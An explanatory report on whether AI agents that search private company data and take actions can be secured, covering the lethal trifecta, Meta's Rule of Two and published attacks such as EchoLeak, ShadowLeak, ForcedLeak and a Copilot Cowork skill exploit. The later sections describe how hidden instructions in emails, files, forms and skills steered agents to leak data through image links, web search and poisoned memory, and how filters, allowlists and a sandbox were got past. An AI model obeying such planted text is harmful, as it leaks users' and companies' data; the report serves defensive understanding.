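# Can AI agents that search private data and take actions be made secure?

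## How did company chatbots go from searching documents to taking actions?

A company chatbot is a program that answers employees' questions in ordinary language, using the firm's own documents, mail and messages. Microsoft and OpenAI announced such assistants in March 2023. These mostly found files, summarised meetings or drafted replies, and a person decided what to do with the results. By the summer of 2026, both companies offered assistants that could edit files, carry out tasks and keep working while the user was away. Security researchers had warned since early 2023 that combining these abilities with access to private data is risky, because anyone who can get an assistant to read their text may be able to control what it does. Vendors and critics still disagree about whether engineering can reduce that risk to a level businesses can accept.

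### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a sales manager at a furniture maker types, "What delivery date did we promise the Northgate hotel, and can you confirm it with them?"

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from all the text before it. The text the model processes at any one time is its context window. At the start, it contains the developer's instructions (answer briefly, use company sources), a description of any functions the model may call, and the manager's question. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), by an engineer at the company Liberis, describes the exchange as one growing document in which the user adds some text and the model adds whatever best continues it.

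The model's training data contains nothing about Northgate, so the software around the model looks it up. This step, called retrieval, searches a store of documents and places the passages it finds in the context window, so that the model can answer from them. A common method turns every passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Here the search finds a contract, two internal messages and an email from the hotel's purchasing office. The model writes that the date is 14 May, according to the contract. A search chatbot stops there, and the manager writes to the hotel herself.

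To confirm the date for her, the assistant needs tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching mail, opening a web address, sending a message or running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model alone can only emit text, and another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. So the developer's software checks the output for a request in an agreed format, such as the name of the mail function with an address and a message. The software then runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. The model might look up the purchasing officer's address, find a later email that contradicts the contract, search again, and only then call the function that sends the message. An LLM that calls tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last, is an agent.

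The hotel's email came from outside the company, but it sits in the same context window as the manager's request and the developer's instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model do what an attacker wants. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user. If someone had hidden an instruction in the hotel's email, the search chatbot might have given the manager a wrong date, but the agent might have emailed the company's price list to a stranger.

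### The argument in four steps

The critics' case runs like this:

1. Companies adopted chatbots as a way to search their private data.
2. They then gave the same systems the power to act: to send messages, open links, change records and run code.
3. The model at the centre cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading.
4. So private data will go on leaking for as long as companies combine these things.

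Simon Willison, an independent software developer who has written about the problem since 2022, says an agent has the "lethal trifecta" when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Untrusted content here means any text or image that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

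The conclusion follows only if nothing outside the model can stop a deceived model from doing harm, a claim critics often leave unstated. If the mail system refuses every message to an address the manager has not approved, a model that follows a stranger's instructions still cannot email the stranger the price list. Much of the dispute between critics and vendors is about how far this kind of protection can go while leaving the agent useful. The claims about what companies bought, and in what order, are easier to check because the products have launch dates.

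### The warnings of early 2023

Willison and others named the attack "prompt injection" in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to an Economist article that Willison (2026) reproduces in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Researchers at first pictured the attacker as a user typing requests designed to get around a chatbot's rules. A user who does this to a public chatbot can embarrass its owner, but usually doesn't put anyone else's mail at risk.

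Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023. They introduced the indirect form of the attack and described how it works in an application with retrieval. The attacker plants text in a source that the application is likely to fetch. When a user asks an innocent question, the application fetches the source, and the planted text enters the context window. If the model has tools, it can use them to report back to the attacker or to do something the user never asked for.

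The researchers tested the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on their own test applications running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read the page open in the Edge browser, and text hidden from human visitors could change its behaviour. The researchers also considered future personal assistants that would read and send mail and hold personal data. An attacker's email could instruct such an assistant to pass on the data, or to send copies of the same instruction to other people, as a computer worm does. These demonstrations and scenarios proved that the attack was possible, but did not measure how often it would succeed against a company's defences.

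Within days, on 1 March 2023, Willison (2023) drew the general lesson that having chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

When MIT Technology Review published *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* in April, OpenAI had just announced that developers could connect ChatGPT to products that browse the internet. Startups were using this to build assistants that book flights and fill calendars. In the article, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, said he expected this to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective".

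The examples in the article were mild by comparison. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, put white text on the white background of his online biography, asking Bing to mention cows. The system later wrote in a biography of him that he had unfortunately won no awards for his work with cows. Greshake made Bing's chatbot pose as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products to try to get the user's credit card details. Nobody in the article had lost company data, and Tramèr was making a forecast about products that were only starting to appear. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, acknowledged the problem and told the magazine there was no silver bullet yet.

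### What the vendors sold, and when

Microsoft's history comes closest to the critics' account. On 16 March 2023 it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams (Microsoft, 2023). Copilot included Business Chat, which answered questions using a worker's calendar, mail, chats, documents, meetings and contacts. In one example, a worker asked it to tell the team how the product strategy had changed, and it would write the update from that morning's meetings and messages. Workers could keep, change or discard what it wrote. In September Microsoft set 1 November as the date for general sale to large customers (Microsoft, 2023), and Neowin gave the price as $30 per user per month.

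Search was a large part of what Microsoft was selling. It promoted the chat feature as one that "combs across your entire universe of data at work", and it stressed the right safeguard for a search product. Mackie (2023) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Now Generally Available* that Microsoft claimed the assistant followed the access permissions a firm's IT department had already set. But the first Copilot could also operate the Office applications to some extent, such as by animating a slide or turning a Word document into a presentation.

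OpenAI did not follow this sequence. On 23 March 2023, one week after Microsoft's announcement, it launched document search and tools together as ChatGPT plugins. One plugin searched a person's or an organisation's files, notes and emails. Others browsed the web or ran code, and outside companies such as Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier supplied more. OpenAI treated searching and acting as different risks. It wrote that the search plugin had no external effects, so the main worry was who was entitled to see which document. It placed limits on the riskier plugins. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code ran without internet access. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

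The first users were a small number of developers and paying subscribers rather than whole companies, but the combination that critics worry about was on the market. Within three months, Willison (2023) reported a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a web page that ChatGPT visited triggered the theft of the user's email.

Connecting an assistant to company systems was still slow because every data source needed its own custom code. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a shared standard instead. A developer writes one connector (a "server") for a system, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. Anthropic supplied ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. The announcement focused on access to data, much as the search products had. Willison (2024), in *Introducing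 the Model Context Protocol*, noted that an application can also use the protocol to offer tools to a model, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) pointed out that models can modify the data in the applications they reach. A firm could now let its assistant both read and change a system through the same connector.

Agents spread through ordinary business software in 2025. Notion, which makes a shared workspace for notes and documents, released agents with its version 3.0 in September. By then, customers of the sales-software company Salesforce already had its Agentforce product, and Willison was collecting reports of data-stealing attacks on both companies' agents. In October, *Agentic AI and Security* observed that the term "agents" had at first mostly meant coding assistants but now covered almost all applications built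 on LLMs.

Office agents also developed from coding assistants, which could take actions before they were adapted for office work. Anthropic's Claude Code, made for programmers, could run commands on their computers. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, called it a general agent disguised as a developer tool. Anthropic said developers soon used it for almost everything besides coding, so the company built Claude Cowork, launched on 12 January 2026. The user picks a folder where the agent can read, edit and create files, and can also connect the agent to outside services and a web browser. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that at launch it was open only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Eleven days after the launch, Anthropic extended it to its business plans. In its launch post,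 *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic warned buyers about prompt injection and acknowledged that securing an agent's actions was still "an active area of development".

The two routes met on 9 March 2026, when Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which Kahn (2026) reported was built on top of Claude Cowork. It became generally available in June. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, Microsoft promised a completed result, "not just a draft or a recommendation", which is a fair indication of how far company chatbots had come since 2023. Microsoft also said that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using it, but this is Microsoft's own count, and a company would be included even if only one team was using the product.

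OpenAI made a similar move on 9 July with ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses the technology behind its coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an example in which the agent runs on a schedule while the user is away, updating documents from new Teams and Slack messages and sharing the important changes with colleagues. Users can require the agent to ask before acting, and administrators can restrict which tools it connects to.

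Microsoft offered search first and added action later, within the same product. Copilot Cowork requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and opens from a switch inside the same app, so firms that bought an assistant to find and draft things can now turn on an agent there. ChatGPT plugins offered both search and action from the first day, and Claude Cowork gained them in the reverse order. The order doesn't change the security argument, because a leak depends on what an agent can reach and do. It matters more for oversight. A firm that reviewed Copilot in 2023 as a tool for reading documents may never have asked what would follow if it could also act. Microsoft ships Copilot Cowork switched off, so an administrator at least has to make a new decision before enabling it.

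### How many companies use agents

The best recent figures come from a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots remain more common, with 47% of all respondents saying their organisation was scaling them across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

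These figures come from employees and executives describing their own firms, and "scaling" is loose enough to allow optimistic answers. The survey also closed before Copilot Cowork went on general sale and before ChatGPT Work existed, so it probably misses some of this year's growth. McKinsey defines an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps by itself. This is a bigger problem for assessing security, because the definition covers both an agent that reconciles invoices on a closed network and one that reads and answers strangers' emails. The breakdown by function helps only slightly in telling such uses apart. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 11% in knowledge management, the work of organising and finding what a company knows, which is where the search chatbots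 started. Manufacturing was lowest, at 3%.

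## Why is searching private data riskier once the assistant can act?

An agent that answers strangers' emails is much riskier than one that reconciles invoices on a closed network, even if both run on the same model with the same permissions, because a stranger can send the model text and so gain some use of those permissions. Programmers ran into this problem, which they call the confused deputy, in the 1970s.

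### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write its notes over the billing records.

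Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the operators and some from whoever ran it, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He also noted that the code was correct when first written and became wrong only when the operators granted the extra permission. Companies repeat that step when they add tools to a search assistant. The model, the mailbox and the hostile email can all stay the same, but an email that used to corrupt an answer can now make the assistant send a message or change a file.

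A company assistant normally works with the permissions of the employee using it. This helps stop employees from snooping, since a junior clerk's assistant can't open board papers that the clerk can't. But it does little against an outsider who steers the assistant with an email, because the assistant still passes every access check that the employee would. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges in an account of its defences that these attacks rely on the application having the same access as the user.

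Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler one of these tokens, so the compiler would never use its own authority on the user's behalf. An email comes with no such token, and once its text enters the context window, the assistant has the same permissions no matter who wrote it.

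In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells designers to estimate the damage by imagining the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside supplier can't search a company's shared drive, so an assistant reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to search it either.

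Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the confused deputy problem, but it would also forbid much of what companies buy these assistants to do, such as comparing a supplier's email with an internal contract for an employee who can open both. In practice, companies need to know how far they can safely relax the rule.

### What a data thief needs

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains fairly precisely why the ability to act increases the risk of data theft. The trifecta consists of untrusted content, which brings in the attacker's instructions; private data, which the attacker wants; and outward communication, which sends that data to the attacker.

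If the agent reads no untrusted content, an attacker has no way to instruct the model. If it has no access to private data, the model may follow the attacker's instructions but will find nothing worth stealing. If it cannot communicate outward, the model can still follow those instructions and find the data, but it can only put the data in an answer to the employee.

An agent that truly lacks one of the three parts cannot leak private data to the attacker, even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads. Once an agent has all three, it is safe only as long as the model, or some check around it, keeps catching the attacks.

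It is easy to miscount the parts an agent has, because one tool can supply two of them. Mail search does, since a mailbox holds both the employee's private correspondence and messages from strangers. Separate tools can also supply the full set together. A connector to the company's files and a connector that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both has every part. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol for encouraging users to mix connectors from different sources, which leaves no single vendor able to protect them from the combination.

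A mail assistant gets private data and untrusted content from the same tool, so the obvious thing to remove is outward communication. Willison considers it by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. Companies then have to work out everything that counts as outward communication.

### One email and five assistants

In this invented example, Aldgrove Timber sells oak to a furniture maker and emails a revised quotation to Dana, the furniture maker's buyer. Someone at Aldgrove has hidden instructions for AI assistants in the email, in white text on a white background. Dana's assistant can search everything she can open: her mailbox, a shared folder containing rival suppliers' quotations, and the list of bank accounts her company uses to pay its suppliers. She asks it which supplier has the cheapest oak.

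The table shows the worst case, in which the model follows the hidden text completely. Each of the last three rows adds one ability to an assistant that searches mail from outside and answers in plain text. For example, the assistant that can change records cannot send email or display images.

| Dana's assistant | What Aldgrove could make it read | What it could send to Aldgrove | What Aldgrove could alter |
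|---|---|---|---|
| Searches internal files only, with no outside content | Nothing, because the email never reaches the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Searches outside mail too, and answers in plain text | Anything Dana can open | Nothing | The answer Dana reads |
| The same, and displays web images or links | Anything Dana can open | As much text as fits in web addresses, when an image loads or Dana clicks a link | The answer Dana reads |
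| The same as plain text, with permission to send email | Anything Dana can open | Whole documents | Dana's answer, and what other people receive in her name |
| The same as plain text, with permission to change records | Anything Dana can open | Nothing, unless outsiders can see the records | Dana's answer, and any record she can edit, including bank details |

The assistant that searches only internal files is safe from Aldgrove as long as those files contain nothing from outside. If Dana pastes the quotation into the shared folder, the hidden text may be copied too.

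Colleagues can plant text too. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) applied the confused deputy problem to Microsoft 365 Copilot and considered an attacker who wants to corrupt the answer another employee receives. The answer might contain false information, true information selected to support one side, or confidential material the employee has no permission to see. None of this requires the assistant to send or change anything.

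Once the assistant reads outside mail, Aldgrove can make it search the rivals' quotations, but if its answers are plain text, the results appear only on Dana's screen. The data stays inside the company as long as the search runs on the company's own systems, because a web search sends the query to somebody else, and Dana doesn't send the data out herself. She might do that if the answer suggests replying to Aldgrove with the other quotations "for comparison".

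### Displaying a picture can send data

Letting an assistant display images gives it a way to send out private data, even if search is its only listed tool. When a chat window shows a picture from the web, the employee's browser requests it from a server, using an address that the model has written. Whoever runs the server can record that address, including any private data the model has put in it, such as a rival's price. Microsoft describes this route as needing no action from the user, whereas a link to the attacker's server works only if the user clicks it.

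An assistant's power to act therefore comes in degrees. At the low end, Microsoft describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns something just by seeing whether the assistant used a tool. If Dana's assistant could accept or decline Aldgrove's meeting invitations, accepting could mean yes and declining no. Each reply would reveal only one bit, but seven replies are enough to identify one price among 128 possibilities.

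Sending email is among the riskiest actions. The assistant could attach the whole purchasing folder to a message, or write to Dana's colleagues asking for passwords or payments. Microsoft notes that such messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's own account.

An assistant that may write only to its own user can still leak data, depending on how the message is displayed. Willison noted in May 2026 that Copilot Cowork's emails to the user's own inbox could leak data through the images they contained. Ordinary office actions can also publish information. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of replying to a comment on a project's list of issues, which seems internal even though the public can read the list.

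Reading the assistant's answers is a poor way to catch any of this. Earlier work on privacy had mostly inspected the text that models wrote, so *Silent Egress* (2026) judged agents by the network traffic they produced. It found that agents could send out sensitive information through tool calls without leaving any sign in the text they wrote. Dana might get a correct answer about oak while the rivals' prices went to Aldgrove. To find out whether its search assistant can leak data, a company has to examine what the surrounding software does with the model's output, including how it displays a reply.

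### Keeping secrets does not keep answers accurate

If the furniture maker blocks every outward route, Aldgrove can no longer learn its rivals' prices, but its email can still make the assistant name Aldgrove as the cheapest supplier. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional restricted setting for ChatGPT, has the same limitation. It limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns that hostile text in a saved web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. David C gives a recruitment example in which a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can benefit without obtaining any secrets or having a way to send data out.

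*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets out two separate requirements. The first is that code marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocks any tool call that would send it somewhere it isn't allowed to go. The second is that untrusted text should not distort the model's reasoning. The paper counts a passage as irrelevant to the task if a correct reasoner would give the same answer with or without it. For example, a hidden instruction to prefer the supplier Aldgrove doesn't change the price of Aldgrove's oak, so removing the instruction should not change how the agent ranks the suppliers.

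The test also shows the limit of resistance to injection. If Aldgrove's email states a false price, the statement is relevant, and a model may report it faithfully without obeying any instruction. Dana would make the same mistake if she read the email herself. Companies have long dealt with lying suppliers by checking their claims against other records, and they still need to do so when they use an assistant.

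Permission to change records makes this worse in two ways. First, an edit can do harm without Dana seeing it, whereas a false answer does harm only if she accepts it, and she may notice that last month's price was different. If the assistant can edit the list of bank accounts, it can replace a rival's account number with one that Aldgrove controls, and the next payment run may send the money there. Second, the company can be harmed even if nothing confidential leaves it. Tymshare lost its billing records without leaking anything.

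The changed record may also outlast the conversation. Another employee's assistant could later find it in a file that looks internal. Even the assistant that never reads outside mail could find it there, so Aldgrove's text could reach the one configuration that seemed protected from it. A company that lets agents write to shared records needs to keep track of which entries came from untrusted content, or it will gradually lose the ability to tell which files it can trust.

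### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a rule on 31 October 2025 that covers changed records as well as stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its name from a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and credits Willison's trifecta as an inspiration. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
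- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it is able to change state or to communicate with the outside world.

"State" here means stored information, such as a file, a record or a setting. Meta says that until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. A new session starts with an empty context window. An agent that needs all three in the same session requires at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

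The trifecta covers only data theft, a gap that Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection* when he welcomed Meta's version. Meta expanded private data to include sensitive systems, and outward communication to include changing state. Dana's assistant can change records but cannot communicate outward, so it has only two parts of the trifecta. It has all three of Meta's properties, however, and therefore needs supervision.

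The rule leaves developers to choose which property to give up. Meta's own example is an email assistant under attack from a spam message, and it offers three ways out:

1. The assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes A.
2. It works in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes B.
3. It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which counts as removing C.

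The assistant in the last version can still send email, so "removing" a property can mean restricting it until an attacker can no longer use it. This makes the rule easier to follow, but also easier to meet formally while some risk remains. A deceived assistant could still mislead trusted recipients, such as colleagues.

An agent can also change its configuration partway through a job. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally when it starts reading internal files. Meta calls this a one-way switch. The agent can't safely regain that ability in the same session, because its context window now holds both the private files and whatever it read on the web.

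In an annotated copy of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher questions how easily the properties can be separated in practice. Spam and private letters arrive in the same inbox, so something has to tell them apart before the agent reads either. For a coding agent, Meta proposes filtering material by who wrote it. The researcher thinks this would be very difficult, since most code changes carry no signature proving their author. The researcher also asks whether "state" includes the agent's own notes. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could save an attacker's instruction in one session and read it in the next, so starting with an empty context window would protect less than it seems to.

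Willison at first liked the rule without reservation, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state. He argued that this pair could do harm even without access to anything private, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Suppose Dana's assistant can't open any mail archive or shared file, but reads new supplier emails and can cancel timber orders. It has no secrets to leak, but a hostile email could still stop the factory by getting the assistant to cancel those orders.

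Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B could write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in a sealed test environment. On that reading, the ordering system is sensitive, so Dana's assistant has all three properties and the rule already forbids it to work alone. Meta also changed the label on the pairs of properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

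The reply answers Willison's objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Someone now has to decide which systems matter, and most business software will. It also makes the properties overlap. Searching an inbox combines A and B, and permission to cancel orders combines B and C. A mail connector that can both search and send combines all three, so a firm can use up its allowance by switching on one ordinary feature.

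The new label also suits the remaining pairs better. An assistant that reads outside mail and gives Dana plain-text answers has A and B, which the rule permits, but it can still mislead her. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule doesn't prevent. That description is reasonable if Dana is choosing between two similar quotations, but less so if she asks which account to pay and transfers the money based on the answer.

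Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older security principles, especially giving each program only the permissions it needs. The company acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that some of the most popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule. Its example is an agent that works in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Several of the office agents that companies began buying in 2026 are advertised as working this way.

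## What flaws have researchers found in products companies use?

Security companies have attacked real office assistants much as Aldgrove Timber attacked Dana's, by planting text where an assistant would read it and then trying to get private data out. Since January 2025 they have found such flaws in products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Notion, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The best-documented case involved an assistant that couldn't even send an email.

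### A search assistant that leaked

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and it is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to email an employee who used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search could fetch that email along with the company's own documents. Text in the email then directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window, which could include the conversation so far and anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams messages.

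Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based largely on Aim's findings, that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data leaked instead through an image in Copilot's answer. Dana's assistant could leak data the same way once it displayed web images.

Microsoft had put a safeguard at each stage, but Aim's researchers got past all three. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) was supposed to stop hostile instructions before they reached the model. Office email is full of instructions from one person to another, and Ravia (2025), in the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says this makes a hostile email inherently difficult to recognise as an attack. A filter was meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.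 A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from elsewhere.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or approve anything. It still depended on Copilot's search retrieving the hostile email, so the researchers made the email cover several subjects employees commonly ask about.

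Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything.

The novelty of the EchoLeak attack is disputed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being turned into concrete data theft from a live AI product. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and Rehberger had demonstrated stealing a ChatGPT user's email two years earlier. Ravia's narrower claim holds up better: earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or severely limited what the attacker could take, and EchoLeak did neither.

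### Leaks from OpenAI's servers

A week after EchoLeak became public, the security company Radware reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents before it writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which an inbox held a personnel email containing an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, the agent read both messages and then requested a web address that contained the employee's details.

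In ShadowLeak, the agent made this request with its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the company's network. Nothing appeared on the user's screen either. Radware argues that the usual corporate defences could not have detected it. In EchoLeak, the request for the image came from the employee's side, where the company might have noticed or blocked it.

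Radware also describes its failed attempts. The agent recognised the early, blunt requests as malicious and refused them. It also refused several reworded versions, and later ones worked only some of the time. The final version succeeded in every test, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. The model therefore had some resistance to deception, but an attacker can test requests on their own account until one works, and then use only that one on the victim.

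OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that when the company attacked ChatGPT again, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so it could no longer add private data to the end. Radware found another way to leak data without breaking this rule, and reported it on 26 September. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 16 December.

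ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. OpenAI had already restricted the use of memory alongside connected services such as Gmail, but a file that the user shared once could still plant instructions in memory, and ChatGPT would follow them in later conversations. The annotated copy of Meta's Rule of Two had raised this problem with agents that keep notes. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that did not require sending any data out.

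### Hostile text in files and forms

Companies have some experience treating email from strangers as dangerous, but they may be less careful with a document a colleague has saved or an enquiry sent through their own website.

Notion released its agents in September 2025, and Willison described an attack on them a day later. Abi Raghuram, of the security company CodeIntegrity, had hidden instructions in a PDF, which The Decoder says he and his colleagues disguised as a customer feedback report. In the demonstration, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, read a list of clients and the revenue from each, then sent the information out through its web search tool.

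The Decoder reported that Notion responded with a security update. Notion now mentions the abuse of web search on a help page about prompt injection, which it calls an industry-wide challenge. The risk factors on the page closely match Willison's trifecta. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that this combination is "basically the point of AI agents".

Noma, another security company, found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. Many companies have a web form where possible customers can leave their details, and Salesforce can save each submission as a sales lead in the company's customer database. An outsider could put instructions for the agent in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent could follow those instructions, gather customer records and send them out through a request for an image.

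From 8 September 2025, Salesforce allowed its agents to use only web addresses on an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce also secured an expired web domain, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. If an expired domain stays on an approved list, anyone who registers it controls an address that agents are allowed to use.

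Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported that Noma advised customers to check their existing leads for suspicious entries. The advice was sensible because blocking the route by which data could leave had not removed any hostile text already in the database.

### Products that worked as designed

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist product lets one AI agent find another and pass work to it. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an attacker could use hostile text to make an agent with few powers recruit one with more. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the recruited agents could copy and send out company data, change records and give the attacker greater access.

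The problem came from the default settings, which put agents into teams and let them discover one another. Costello said it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni found that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as designed and updated its documentation to make the behaviour clearer. AppOmni advised customers to supervise what their agents do, keep agents with different duties apart and turn off the settings that let them act without approval.

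ServiceNow's answer is defensible in a narrow sense, since customers may want agents to cooperate. But it leaves each customer to discover that an attacker could do more through a weak agent than its permissions suggest. A reviewer who checks each agent separately could approve them all and miss this danger.

PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, also described a finding it published in May 2026 as a design risk rather than a bug. The finding concerned Copilot Cowork, which was then available only as a preview. Users can give this agent "skills", files of instructions for particular jobs, and many people download them from the internet. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an 81-line skill file with five hostile lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent opened the skill and followed the hostile lines.

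The agent could reach nearly every file that the user could open. For some of those files, it could also create download links that work for anyone who has them. It put such links into a Teams message to the user, and opening the message sent the links to the attacker's server. Microsoft wrote in its documentation that Copilot Cowork would ask permission before sending email or posting in Teams, but it didn't ask when the user was the only recipient, and users could not change this. The exception is safe only if a message to the user discloses nothing to anyone else, but a message that contains an image from outside can disclose data.

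PromptArmor's attack worked in all five of its trials. In the first tests, Copilot Cowork could choose between two Claude models. PromptArmor then selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, and the same hostile text worked again. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and gave away more documents. Users can also schedule a job like the weekly review to run repeatedly, and then nobody would be watching as the agent collected the files.

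PromptArmor did not report a fix for this behaviour. It told administrators they could block downloads from sensitive sites, but people could then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in the same product. Copilot Cowork runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no access to untrusted servers. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* showed that hostile code in a skill could get around this restriction. Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August 2026.

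### How much the demonstrations prove

Researchers who try to break an assistant and fail usually don't publish the attempt. The published cases therefore show that leaks were possible in widely sold products, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to suffer one.

The success rates don't help much with that question either. PromptArmor succeeded five times out of five, but with one finished attack on one arrangement of files, and Radware reached 100% only after a series of failures. Both figures apply to an attacker who has already found something that works. SC Media gave EchoLeak's severity score as 9.3 out of 10, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* put ForcedLeak's at 9.4. Such scores rate how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, not whether anyone has tried.

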